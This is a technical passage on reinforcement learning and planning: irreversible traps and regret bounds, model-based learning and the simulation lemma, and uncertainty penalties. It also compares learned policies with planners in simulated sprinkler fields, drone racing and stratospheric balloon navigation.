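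Adding a third option, staying outside, does not solve the problem. If staying outside gives less reward than Heaven, a learner that never opens a door also has regret that grows in proportion to time. It avoids Hell only if staying outside is harmless, and a learner without prior knowledge cannot determine that in advance either.

The argument proves that every learner fails in some world, but not that a given learner will fail in the world it operates in, or that dangerous worlds are common. A frozen policy can also take a fatal action in a situation its makers never tested.

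### How the standard bounds exclude traps

Jaksch and colleagues proved a limit on UCRL2's regret by assuming a finite diameter, so their result is consistent with the fact that no learner can limit its regret in Heaven or Hell. A finite diameter means that for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second in a finite number of steps on average. Researchers call such an MDP *communicating*. A locked yard that never opens makes the diameter infinite, and the bound no longer limits regret. If a caretaker opens the yard once a week and the robot takes one step per second, the diameter is finite but in the hundreds of thousands, and the bound rises accordingly.

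Changing the exploration rule does not remove the assumption. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) extends Thompson sampling to MDPs, but its regret bound also covers only communicating MDPs. Bounds that use the span instead of the diameter allow some states that the agent can never revisit, but only states that it would eventually leave under any policy.

Optimism is a poor guide near a trap. If the robot has never opened the yard door, a model in which the yard has the best rewards in the building is still plausible, so UCRL2 favors going in.

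Another way to obtain a bound is to redefine regret, as some researchers do, by comparing the learner with an optimal agent that starts from wherever the learner has ended up. Zamir and colleagues explain that this kind of regret can stay low without assuming that the learner can get back. Plaut and colleagues object that a learner that has entered Hell then counts as successful, since no agent could do better from there. Low regret of this kind is therefore no evidence that a system avoids accidents. Resetting the learner to a safe start at regular intervals also removes traps, which is easy in a simulator but impossible once a real aircraft has crashed.

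Unreachable states, like traps, make the diameter infinite. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) considers a learner that does not know whether the best region is hard or impossible to reach. In its example, the best average reward is 1 if the region can be reached, however unlikely each attempt is to succeed, and 1/2 if it cannot. The learner has to keep trying to reach the region, and without prior knowledge its regret cannot stay logarithmic.

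*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) concludes that agents that must eventually do as well as possible in every environment they consider have to "try everything" infinitely often. Every possible event, including the agent's destruction, therefore either happens at some point or becomes impossible to bring about. An agent that can no longer destroy itself has usually lost most of its other abilities too.

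The theorem assumes that the agent must eventually succeed in every environment. It does not apply to the Bayesian delivery robot, which may give up on a good corridor after one blocked trip. An engineer can therefore avoid this result by accepting a system that sometimes settles on an option that is not the best.

### Prior knowledge, caution and asking for help

The argument assumes that the learner has no prior knowledge, so the most direct reply is to supply some. Engineers know that stairs are dangerous and can use constraints or a separate safety filter to keep the robot off them. A planner can also weigh the danger against the possible benefit. Suppose an untried door has an even chance of being a shortcut that saves a minute on each of 1,000 remaining deliveries. Trying it would then save about 500 minutes on average. If the robot might instead lock itself in for good, and its owners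 consider losing it as bad as losing 10,000 minutes, trying the door is worthwhile as long as the chance of getting locked in is below 5%.

This calculation accepts a small risk of losing the robot. It also depends on the 5% estimate being accurate. If the engineers estimate the danger at 1% when it is really 20%, the robot will open the door. Experience can correct an ordinary mistake in the prior, such as a wrong value for q, but if the prior understates the danger of a trap, the first evidence of the mistake is the accident itself.

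A cautious agent avoids unfamiliar actions, giving up some reward for safety. A robot that always takes the long route loses at most 6 minutes per trip, even if the corridor is never blocked, and many owners would accept that. This approach works only where a familiar action is known to be safe. A robot can usually stop where it is, but an aeroplane in flight cannot, and for two aircraft on a collision course, continuing as before is dangerous.

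A robot that lacks knowledge can ask a person for it before acting. Plaut and colleagues designed a learner that mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that its average loss per step, compared with the mentor, shrinks towards zero even when some actions are irreversible, and that it asks less and less often. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), covered only how to avoid disaster and noted that very little theory existed on earning high reward as well.

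The guarantee depends on the mentor being available and on what the agent learned in one state carrying over to similar ones, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If a wet floor looks just like a dry one to the robot's sensors, the robot will not detect that it should ask for help. The agent's performance also approaches only that of the mentor, who may not be very good. Plaut and colleagues report that Kosoy proved a stronger result in 2019. If the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, the agent can eventually do as well as possible. That proof requires finite numbers of states and possible models.

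Learning from a mentor may also take a very long time. In a theorem by Plaut and colleagues, the upper bound on regret grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. Halving the bound on average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten.

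## Learning a model and then planning with it

A system can also learn the transition probabilities from experience and then plan with them. This approach, called *model-based* reinforcement learning, falls between planning with a model supplied entirely by engineers, as in ACAS X, and Q-learning, which uses no model.

In *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems*, Kungurtsev, Di Frenna and colleagues (2026) describe a care robot near the first end. Its engineers know the physics of its motion except for a small gyroscopic effect in a new drive, which the robot has to learn in use. They argue that safety guarantees have to come from the physics, because learning from samples can make a rare disaster less likely but cannot rule it out. Robots that learn to predict the future from camera images alone are near the other end.

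### Fitting a model and treating it as true

The simplest method is to estimate the model from data and then plan as if the estimate were exact, which control engineers call *certainty equivalence*. If the delivery robot makes 20 trial trips through the corridor and finds it blocked on four, it estimates q at 0.2 and takes the corridor from then on.

An error in the estimate matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of the 0.375 threshold. If the true q is 0.2, the robot will choose the wrong route 26% of the time after five trial trips, but only 3% of the time after 20. The method's weakness is that it ignores how much data the estimate is based on. If the robot made a single trip and found the route blocked, it would estimate q at 1 and never try that route again, whereas a planner with a belief over models would take into account that it had only one observation.

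### How much data a fitted model saves

The clearest theoretical comparison comes from Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. The linear-quadratic regulator is a standard control problem. The state x is a list of n numbers, such as a hovering drone's deviations from its target position, and the action u is a list of d numbers, such as its motor adjustments. The next state is

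A × x + B × u + random noise

where A and B are fixed tables of numbers. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the action. The best policy multiplies the state by another fixed table, K, which engineers can calculate from A and B.

A model-based learner estimates A and B from recorded trials and calculates K from the estimates. A model-free learner using REINFORCE adjusts K directly after each trial. Tu and Recht compared the two after a large number of trials, N, each lasting T steps. For both, the extra cost compared with the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but it grows at different rates with the size of the problem. The last column ignores constants and takes n = 10, d = 5 and T = 100:

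| Method | Extra cost | Trials needed, relative to the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | nd/N | 1 |
| REINFORCE with exact advantages | nd²/N | 5 |
| REINFORCE after subtracting exact values | Tn²d/N | 1,000 |
| REINFORCE with no such correction | T²n³d/N | 1,000,000 |

The middle rows make REINFORCE look better than it would be in practice, because a real learner would have to estimate the advantages or values from the same data. Tu and Recht also prove that no method can improve on the fitted model's dependence on n and d in these problems. The fitted model does better partly because it learns from n new numbers at every step of a trial, while REINFORCE learns only from costs.

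The result covers a narrow family of problems in which actions carry no penalty and can completely cancel the state's drift. Tu and Recht chose it because policy gradients are guaranteed to reach the best policy there. Their result for evaluating a fixed policy is broader. With enough data, a fitted model always estimates the policy's values more accurately than a standard temporal-difference method, and in some problems it needs n times less data. They also cite a family of problems with H steps in which any model-free method needs about 2ᴴ samples (more than a billion when H is 30), while a model-based one needs a number that grows only as a power of H.

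In *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2024) improve on earlier model-free methods for the discounted problem. Their method gets within ε of the lowest cost after about 1/ε trials. The best earlier method that did not require repeating a trial from exactly the same starting state needed about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 trials instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The new method must start from a policy that keeps the system stable. It improves how the number of trials depends on accuracy, not on the number of dimensions, so it does not show that Tu and Recht's gap has closed. A survey, *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022), describes certainty equivalence as optimal for this problem when the data are fixed in advance.

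The comparison favors fitted models because both the real system and the model are linear. Tu and Recht mention a rule of thumb among practitioners that model-free methods need more data but eventually perform better, because errors in a model do not limit their performance.

### Mixing real and imagined experience

A learner can also use its model to produce extra practice. Richard Sutton proposed this in 1991 under the name *Dyna*. After each real step, the learner updates its values as in Q-learning and records the outcome in its model. It then draws imagined steps from the model and updates its values from those too.

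In the journey with the slow lift, the robot ended with an estimate of 11.5 minutes for the corridor and 4 for the lift. A plain Q-learner keeps the 11.5 until it next takes the corridor. A Dyna learner can simulate the trip using its learned model, with 4 minutes to the lobby and 4 from there. One simulated trip lowers the corridor estimate to 11.15 minutes, and after 50 it is almost exactly 8.

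The estimate of 8 minutes is too low. The model contains one clear trip through the corridor, so every imagined trip is also clear. If the corridor is blocked on one trip in five and the lift does take 4 minutes, the journey averages 11.2 minutes, and the imagined practice has made a good estimate worse. Imagined experience helps the learner update its values more quickly from what it has observed, but adds no new information about the world.

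An *ensemble* gives some warning of this problem. The learner fits several models to random resamplings of the same data and compares their predictions. After ten trips with two blockages, five models might estimate q at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. After a thousand trips, they would all be close to the true value. The spread of their estimates therefore measures uncertainty about the model, not the randomness of single trips.

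Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, use an ensemble of five neural networks to predict a robot's motion 50 times a second. Each network predicts an average and a spread for the next observation. The spread represents randomness in the world, so only differences between the five averages count as disagreement. When the networks predicted further ahead by feeding their own predictions back in, their disagreement rose along with their error.

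### Planning in a learned internal representation

Predicting every pixel of a future camera image takes a lot of computation, and most pixels are irrelevant to the decision. Many systems therefore learn to compress each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and to predict how this state changes.

MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019 for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, uses three networks. The first turns the observation into a latent state, which need not contain enough information to reconstruct the observation. The second predicts the next latent state and the reward for any action. The third estimates the value of a latent state and which actions are promising. Tree search then runs on these predictions as it would on a supplied simulator. Training adjusts all three networks so that predicted rewards match the rewards received, predicted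 values match later results, and predicted actions match those selected by the search.

The Dreamer series (2019–2023) trains its latent state to reconstruct the observation as well as to predict rewards. It then trains an actor and a critic on imagined sequences of latent states, so the finished policy acts without searching. Its predecessor, PlaNet, used the latent model to plan at each step. MuZero's latent state leaves out detail that doesn't affect the reward, which saves effort, but if engineers later change the reward, the latent state may lack information the new reward depends on.

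### How a small model error grows

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002, limits how far errors in a model can distort a value. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare a real MDP with a model that has the same states, actions and discount factor. The same policy runs in both, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. In every state, the model's expected reward is within ε_R of the true one. Its probabilities for the next state, with the differences added up over all next states, are within ε_T of the true ones. The value of any state in the model is then within

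ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T ÷ (2 × (1 − γ)²)

of its real value.

With a discount factor of 0.99, a transition error ε_T of 0.01 and exact rewards, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0002, or 49.5. The largest possible value is 100, from a reward of 1 at every step forever. A transition error of 0.01 means the model puts half a percent of the probability on the wrong next states, because the sum counts probability moved from one state to another twice. Such a model could misjudge a value by almost half the possible range. If one percent is in the wrong place, the limit is 99, which guarantees almost nothing.

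How far the planner looks ahead matters most. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same transition error allows a difference of only 0.45 out of a possible 10. Errors in the reward have less effect, and at a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the limit.

Lobel and Parr show that the original lemma is too pessimistic. It adds another half percent of misplaced probability at every step, so after 200 steps more than all of it would be in the wrong place. They instead follow the probability that is still in the right place. At least 99.5% of it stays right at each step, which leaves 61% after 100 steps. Their limit is

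1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) ÷ (1 − γ × (1 − ε_T/2))

or 33.1 in the example. No tighter limit holds under the same assumptions. Suppose a robot really earns 1 per step forever, but its model includes a 1-in-200 chance at each step of falling into a state that earns nothing. The true value is 100, and the model's is 66.9.

The lemma compares one policy in two environments. A planner chooses its policy using the model, so it can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it picks. It can therefore lose up to twice the limit in reward, or 66.2 out of 100.

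These are worst cases, in which the errors all push in the same direction. But few learned models meet the assumption of a small error in every state, since they are accurate only where they had data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma for this case. Its limit depends on the model's error on the data and on how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Planning weakens this guarantee because it is meant to produce a different, better policy.

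Because nobody can tighten the limit, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train the model. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers agents that skip the simulation and choose actions by predicting each candidate action's final result on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent instead simulates 20 steps with an error of 0.02 in each, the errors can add up to 0.4 before it evaluates the outcome. A network that predicts the result directly has only its own error, although that error isn't guaranteed to be smaller.

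### Why planning finds the model's mistakes

A planner picks the action with the best predicted result, so it tends to favour predictions that are too optimistic, as Q-learning does. If 20 routes all take 10 minutes and a model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the lowest estimate will be 8.1 minutes on average.

That mistake is harmless because the routes are equally good, but a similar mistake is dangerous when the route that looks best is a bad one. If the robot's records contain only flat floors, its model may predict that a stairwell is a two-minute shortcut. A more thorough search makes the planner more likely to find such an error. Researchers call planning that takes advantage of these errors *model exploitation*. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that weights the model's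 error in each state by how often the policy visits that state inside the model. So even if a model is accurate everywhere the robot has been, its estimate of a policy can be wrong when the policy often visits other states inside the model.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the imagined reward:

predicted reward − λ × disagreement within the ensemble

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar action has a predicted reward of 5 and no disagreement, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 8 and a disagreement of 4. With λ at 0.5, the unfamiliar action still wins, 6 to 5. With λ at 1, it loses, 4 to 5.

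Li and colleagues tested different penalties on ANYmal D, a four-legged walking robot. With λ at 0.5 or less, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but under the real dynamics the robot collided with things or could not walk at all. With λ at 2 or more, it often stood still. A λ of 1 produced a working policy. They acknowledge that the penalty needs careful tuning, perhaps for each task. Rewards in the model cannot guide that tuning, because they can be high for policies that fail under the real dynamics.

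In simulated tests on a robot arm, a humanoid and the four-legged robot, the penalised method did better than versions without a penalty and than a model-free offline method. Ignoring uncertainty caused falls and collisions in the walking robots, but mattered less for the arm, provided the data covered enough situations.

### World models on real robots

Roboticists call a learned predictive model of this kind a *world model*. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) reports that they use such models to train policies, plan, generate data, and evaluate policies before trying them on a robot.

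Li and colleagues trained a walking policy for the physical ANYmal D from about one hour of its own recorded motion, or 180,000 steps, without a physics simulator. Under the training settings they list, the policy can practise for about a billion steps in the learned model, equivalent to nearly eight months of walking. They show the robot walking in a video but do not report a success rate. The data came from a policy that could already walk and did so in a fenced area without falling, so the model needed to be accurate only for ordinary walking.

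Manipulation results are available as success rates. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations and improves it by reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts on a physical robot:

| Task | Imitation only | After learning with the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0 | 68.0 |
| Duck | 95.0 | 100.0 |
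| Push-T | 23.3 | 48.9 |
| Cup | 33.3 | 83.3 |
| Average | 43.4 | 75.1 |

The strongest competing system, π0.5, averaged 61.4%. Two other recent systems, VLA-JEPA and Fast-WAM, averaged 8.8% and 4.0% after the same adaptation. Even the best system overall failed on a quarter of its attempts on average, and on more than half of its attempts at the Push-T task.

### Model uncertainty as a warning of danger

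The penalty for disagreement keeps a policy away from states where its model is unreliable. Engineers also use it as a safety measure, assuming that uncertain states are dangerous. Wang (2026) argues in *Learning from World Feedback*, a workshop paper from July, that this assumption can fail.

Wang simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It sensed distances with a 32-beam laser scanner but could not directly observe how the obstacles moved. Reaching the goal earned 5 points and a collision lost 5, with small deductions for distance and effort. Four kinds of model learned from the same 200 episodes, or about 57,000 steps. The planner used model predictive control, comparing 50 sequences of ten actions at each step. Each model then controlled the robot for 200 episodes:

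| Model | Prediction error | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-state model, as in Dreamer | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics plus a learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Learned without physics | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

Wang used an equivalence test, because failing to find a difference does not show that two systems perform equally. The test checks whether the data rule out a difference of at least a set margin in either direction. With a margin of 1 point, the three single models passed in every pairing, with p-values of 0.003, 0.018 and 0.042. The paper's abstract claims equivalence for all four models, but the ensemble did significantly worse than the model learned without physics. The margin is also generous, because a success and a collision differ by 10 points, so a 1-point drop in the average score equals turning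 one success in ten into a collision.

The latent-state model and the model learned without physics also passed with four other planners. Increasing the training data from 25 to 400 episodes cut the prediction error by a factor of 3.4 but barely changed the reward. In a second environment, a pendulum with hidden damping, two models' errors differed by a factor of eight, but their rewards differed by only about 1%. Wang reports only an ordinary test that found no difference for the pendulum, which is weaker evidence.

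Better predictions did not help partly because the planner's objective penalized effort and distance to the goal, but not collisions. Even with a perfect prediction of a crash, the planner would have had no incentive to avoid it. This explanation applies less to one of the other planners, which added a learned estimate of later reward.

Wang then added four different risk penalties to the planner's cost, with these collision rates over 200 episodes each:

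| Penalty | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 26% | 30% | 34% |
| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time until an obstacle is close | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty seems to have raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Wang reports no test of this difference, and if the two sets of episodes were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. There is much stronger evidence that penalising uncertainty did worse than using the collision predictor (p < 0.0001 at the higher weight).

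The explanation is plausible. The model was most uncertain in open areas where it had little data. It was less uncertain around moving obstacles that the scanner had already picked up, because their paths were easy to predict. A planner that avoids uncertainty may therefore leave open space for a narrow gap beside an obstacle. Overall, though, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to obstacles was weakly positive, at 0.11, and it turned slightly negative only near moving obstacles.

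The success of the distance penalty is less surprising, since it gave the planner obstacle information that its cost function had lacked. Wang tested the penalties only in this two-dimensional simulation and limits the claim to systems with hidden variables and abrupt costs such as collisions. The result does not contradict Li and colleagues, who used the penalty to stop a policy from exploiting its model's errors over long training. Wang's planner had far less opportunity to exploit errors because it compared only 50 short sequences and replanned from new observations at each step.

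Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can show where their predictions are unreliable, but a danger they predict confidently needs its own penalty or constraint. Wang recommends checking any warning signal against recorded accidents before using it. This is easy in a simulator, where the collision predictor learned from about 50,000 labelled examples, but much harder for aircraft, because there are few collisions to learn from.

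## Direct comparisons of learned policies and planners

A comparison between a learned policy and a planner is fair only if both have the same information, computing time and objective. This is hard to arrange, because the two methods do their computing at different times and often can't use the same objective in the same form.

### Crossing a field of sprinklers

In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards*, Iceland, Tuisov and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that has to cross a field 100 units long without getting wet. Nine to twelve rotating sprinklers each sweep a sector with a radius of 10 to 20 units. The sprinklers either turn at a constant 10 degrees per second or change speed at random between 5 and 15 degrees per second. The robot moves one unit per time step, can turn up to 45 degrees each time, and sees either the whole field or only the part within 20 units. In each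 of the four resulting settings, the planner and the learned policy attempted the same 1,000 random fields.

For predictable sprinklers, Iceland and colleagues used A*, a variant of Dijkstra's algorithm that first explores positions with the smallest sum of path length so far and straight-line distance to the goal. When the view is limited, A* replans whenever a new sprinkler blocks its route. They also tried a greedy search that considers only the distance to the goal. For random sprinklers, they used UCT, the sampled tree search with confidence bounds. They trained the learned policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

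| Sprinklers and view | Method | Success | Average path | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, full | A* | 100% | 114 | 39 s before the start |
| | Greedy search | 100% | 137 | 11 s before the start |
| | PPO | 85.3% | 135 | 0.003 s per step |
| Predictable, limited | A* | 96.4% | 117 | Up to 5.7 s to replan, on average |
| | PPO | 81.3% | 136 | 0.003 s per step |
| Random, full | UCT | 52.1% | 183 | 0.1 s per decision |
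| | UCT | 75.6% | 199 | 1 s per decision |
| | PPO | 76.3% | 152 | 0.003 s per step |
| Random, limited | UCT | 74.8% | 200 | 1 s per decision |
| | PPO | 75.9% | 150 | 0.003 s per step |

When the sprinklers were predictable and the whole field was visible, A* found a dry path across every field. The policy failed on about one crossing in seven, so all of these failures were avoidable. The greedy search also never failed, and its paths were about as long as the policy's. The policy's only advantage in this setting was that it needed no computation before the start and only 3 milliseconds per step.

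Iceland and colleagues write that, with random sprinklers, the policy outperformed the search in success rate, speed and path length. With a full view, the difference in success was 7 fields out of 1,000, with a sampling error of about 19 fields. Because both methods attempted the same fields, this difference could still be meaningful, but only if their outcomes differed on no more than about a dozen fields. The advantages in speed and path length are clear. The policy's paths were almost a quarter shorter, and the search succeeded only 3.9% of the time when it had 2 milliseconds per decision, close to what the policy used.

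### How even the conditions were

The search and the policy had similar information about the sprinklers. The search sampled their possible future movements, while the policy received images in which the colour of each sprinkler showed its speed. However, the policy was trained on fields from the same random generator as the test fields, so the results do not show how it would perform on a different kind of field.

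The comparison was less even in computing time. Iceland and colleagues limited the search to one processor core and did not count the policy's training. For each random setting, training took 200 million steps, the first 120 million of which were shared between settings. At the paper's rate of about 2 million steps per hour, that is about 100 hours. The search takes a second to make each decision and makes one every five steps, so a crossing of 199 steps takes about 40 seconds, and it could complete about 9,000 crossings in 100 hours. An operator who needed fewer would use less computing time with the search, provided the robot could wait a second for each decision.

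The objectives also differed. The policy lost some reward whenever it came within one unit of the spray, so it learned to keep a margin. The search scored the end of each simulated path by its distance from the goal and ignored any sprinkler just beyond that point. A search can avoid this weakness by using a learned estimate of later reward, as MuZero does.

When the search chose a new direction at every step instead of every fifth step, it could not look as far ahead in one second, and its success rate with a full view fell from 75.6% to 15.6%. The results for random sprinklers are therefore evidence about this particular search, and Iceland and colleagues acknowledge that other planners might do better. They did not test an A* planner that assumes each sprinkler keeps its current speed and replans when speeds change, because a fixed prediction would ignore the randomness.

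Their main conclusion is that randomness matters more than limited vision. The drop from 100% for A* to 75.6% for UCT is weak support for this, because the algorithm changed along with the sprinklers. The policy gives a cleaner comparison. Its success rate fell by 9 percentage points when the sprinklers became random and by 4 when only its view became limited.

Changing the reward had as large an effect as making the sprinklers random. Iceland and colleagues cut the reward for reaching the goal from 25 to 5 and raised the reward for progress from 0.005 to 0.1. With predictable sprinklers and a full view, the average path shortened from 135 steps to 127, but success fell from 85% to 75%. If the progress reward applies to each unit of distance, a robot that crossed the whole field originally earned 0.5 for progress and 25 for arriving. After the change, it would have earned 10 for progress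 and 5 for arriving, so a robot that hit the spray near the far side would already have collected most of the available reward.

### Drone racing and the choice of objective

A planner has much less time when the vehicle is a racing drone. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) describes a learned policy that sent 100 commands per second to a small drone as it flew through seven gates in order. Computing the fastest possible flight with the drone's full physics takes hours, so engineers usually split the problem between a planner, which works out a route in advance, and a tracker, which uses model predictive control (MPC) to keep the drone on that route.

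Song and colleagues tested two such systems. In *trajectory tracking*, the route includes a timetable, and the tracker minimizes the squared difference between the drone's state and the planned state at each moment. If the drone falls behind schedule, the tracker steers it towards a point it should already have reached, which can take it into the edge of a gate. *Contouring control* has no timetable. It rewards progress along the path and penalizes distance from it.

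The learned policy had no path to follow. Apart from a small penalty for rotating, its reward at each step was

distance to the next gate before the step − distance after it

so flying from 5 metres away to 4.7 metres away earned 0.3. A collision cost 10 points. The distances gained on the way to a gate add up to the same total at any speed. Speed pays because later rewards are discounted and because a faster drone passes more gates within a training run of fixed length.

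All three methods used the same simple model of the drone. The policy trained on random variations of it, with different amounts of drag and thrust, a technique called domain randomisation. Song and colleagues tested each method from 50 starting positions in simulation and then on a physical drone. The table gives the average lap time and the success rate:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
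|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, varied at random | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple model, the two planning systems were slightly faster than the policy when they finished, but they were far less reliable. The first test favours the policy, which was trained with varying drag and thrust, while the planners used fixed values. The planners could also fly the course reliably at lower speeds. In earlier work, trajectory tracking with reduced thrust had a 100% success rate and a lap time of 6.12 seconds. The policy's advantage was that it crashed less often when flying close to the drone's physical limits.

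Song and colleagues argue that RL won because "it optimizes a better objective", and that it did not optimize its objective any better than the planners did. They support this with two tests. In the first, they trained a policy on the tracker's own objective, and it followed the planned trajectory less accurately than MPC did. In the second, they used the same learning algorithm to train one policy to follow the trajectory and another to make progress towards the gates. They did not vary the physics for either policy. Both did well on the simple model, but only the gate-progress policy passed every gate in the realistic simulator.

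These results show that the objective matters a great deal, but not that using it requires RL, because the study included no planner that optimized gate progress. Song and colleagues wrote that classic optimal control methods could not optimize this objective. Such methods typically follow gradients and need a smooth objective, whereas gate progress jumps when the target switches to the next gate.

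### Planners that optimize race progress

Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, avoided gradients by planning with random samples. At each step, their planner makes thousands of random variations of its previous plan, simulates each one, and weights it in proportion to exp(−cost/λ). A smaller λ gives the lowest-cost variations a larger share of the weight. The new plan is the weighted average of the variations. The planner only calculates the cost of each variation, so the objective can have jumps.

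With the gate-progress objective alone, the planner could steer the drone toward the next gate and away from the current one, which it still had to pass. This could happen when many of the predicted positions, which extend only 0.6 seconds ahead in the simulations, lay beyond the current gate. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the current gate when the drone is close to it. In simulation, the planner then completed three laps on each of three courses in 2% to 4% more time than a minimum-time trajectory computed in advance.

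On a physical drone flying a small circular course, the planner took 6.56 seconds, against a theoretical best of 6.33. Contouring control with a conventional solver was faster, at 5.84 seconds, but passed the gates less accurately. The drone's onboard computer could handle only 2,048 variations per step, a quarter of the number used in simulation. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the planner with a learned policy or report success rates, so their results show that a planner can optimize gate progress in real time, but not that it is as robust as the policy.

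Evidence on robustness comes from Krinner, Romero and colleagues (2024), in *MPCC++*, who kept contouring control but changed how it deals with the gates. The earlier version used a higher penalty for leaving the path near a gate. This forces a compromise between speed and accuracy at every gate, and does not rule out a collision. Krinner and colleagues instead defined a tunnel that narrows at each gate. Inside it, the controller is free to take the fastest line. They tuned its eight settings automatically over 600 simulated flights of three laps each. On the same course and type of drone as in Song and colleagues' comparison, the physical flights gave these results:

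| Controller | Lap time | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, tuned in the same way | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| With the tunnel | 5.41 s | 100% |
| With the tunnel and a model corrected from flight data | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

The first two controllers used the same simple model and tuning method, so the tunnel probably accounts for most of the difference between them. The last row repeats Song and colleagues' figures, and Krinner and colleagues flew only ten flights per controller. If the learned policy has an 85% chance of completing a flight, an equally reliable controller would still complete ten out of ten about one time in five. The lap times are practically equal. Krinner and colleagues proved that their controller always stays within the tunnel if its model is right, but the version they flew enforces the tunnel walls with a steep penalty, which the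 proof does not cover.

These planners weaken the case that learning has an inherent advantage in drone racing. Song and colleagues were right that the planners they tested had poor objectives, but engineers could improve those objectives without replacing the planner. Krinner and colleagues say, however, that their controller required considerably more engineering than RL, including work on the solver's time limits, cases where the solver finds no solution, and delays.

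The "better objective" explanation also fits car racing poorly. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes a learned policy that set superhuman lap times in the video game Gran Turismo. The policy's reward was progress along the centre line minus a penalty for hitting walls, which the paper identifies as the objective of contouring control. If both methods had essentially the same objective, the policy's advantage must have come from something else, perhaps from optimizing over a longer period than an online planner can. *Race to Recovery* concludes that RL outperforms the best MPC at the limits of handling. That conclusion is too strong for drones, given Krinner and colleagues' results.

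Unequal conditions have also affected simpler comparisons. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examined studies in which drones had to follow a given path. The conventional controllers in these studies were fixed formulas with adjustable settings, not planners. In all four of the listed studies that ran both types, researchers had optimized only the learned controller for the task's objective. Learned controllers sometimes also had practice on the test task or information about the path ahead that the conventional ones lacked. Once Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences, the two performed about equally, though the learned controller recovered faster from a disturbance and the conventional one settled closer to the path.

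### Racing against people

The best-known racing results compare a learned policy with people, so they provide little evidence about planners. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced their system, Swift, against three human champions. It won 5 of 9 races against one, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third. Of its ten losses, four followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and two were because it flew more slowly. Swift also recorded the fastest race, by half a second. Its reaction delay was 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras sent four times as many images per second.

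Swift used only its onboard camera and motion sensors, whereas the drones in Song and colleagues' comparison relied on external cameras to measure their position. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested conventional planners in simulation. The planners did as well as Swift or better when they had perfect information about the drone's state and the physics was simple, but their performance collapsed when the state estimates were noisy and the physics realistic. Krinner and colleagues' results don't show whether planners can now match Swift under those conditions, because their controller also relied on external cameras.

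### Balloons in the stratosphere

Loon operated high-altitude balloons that provided internet access but could not steer horizontally. To stay near a ground station, a balloon had to rise or sink into a wind blowing in a useful direction, relying on wind forecasts that were often wrong. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, the 2020 paper on Loon's learned controller, states that these conditions "rule out the use of conventional control techniques".

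The controller learned in simulation and then flew real balloons, including in a 39-day experiment over the Pacific. It did better than Loon's previous system, which Loon's *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as following fixed procedures that engineers wrote by hand. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Loon's balloons spent about 55% of the time within 50 kilometres of their station. The trial showed that a learned policy could beat hand-written rules in real winds, but it did not include a planner and so did not test the claim about conventional control.

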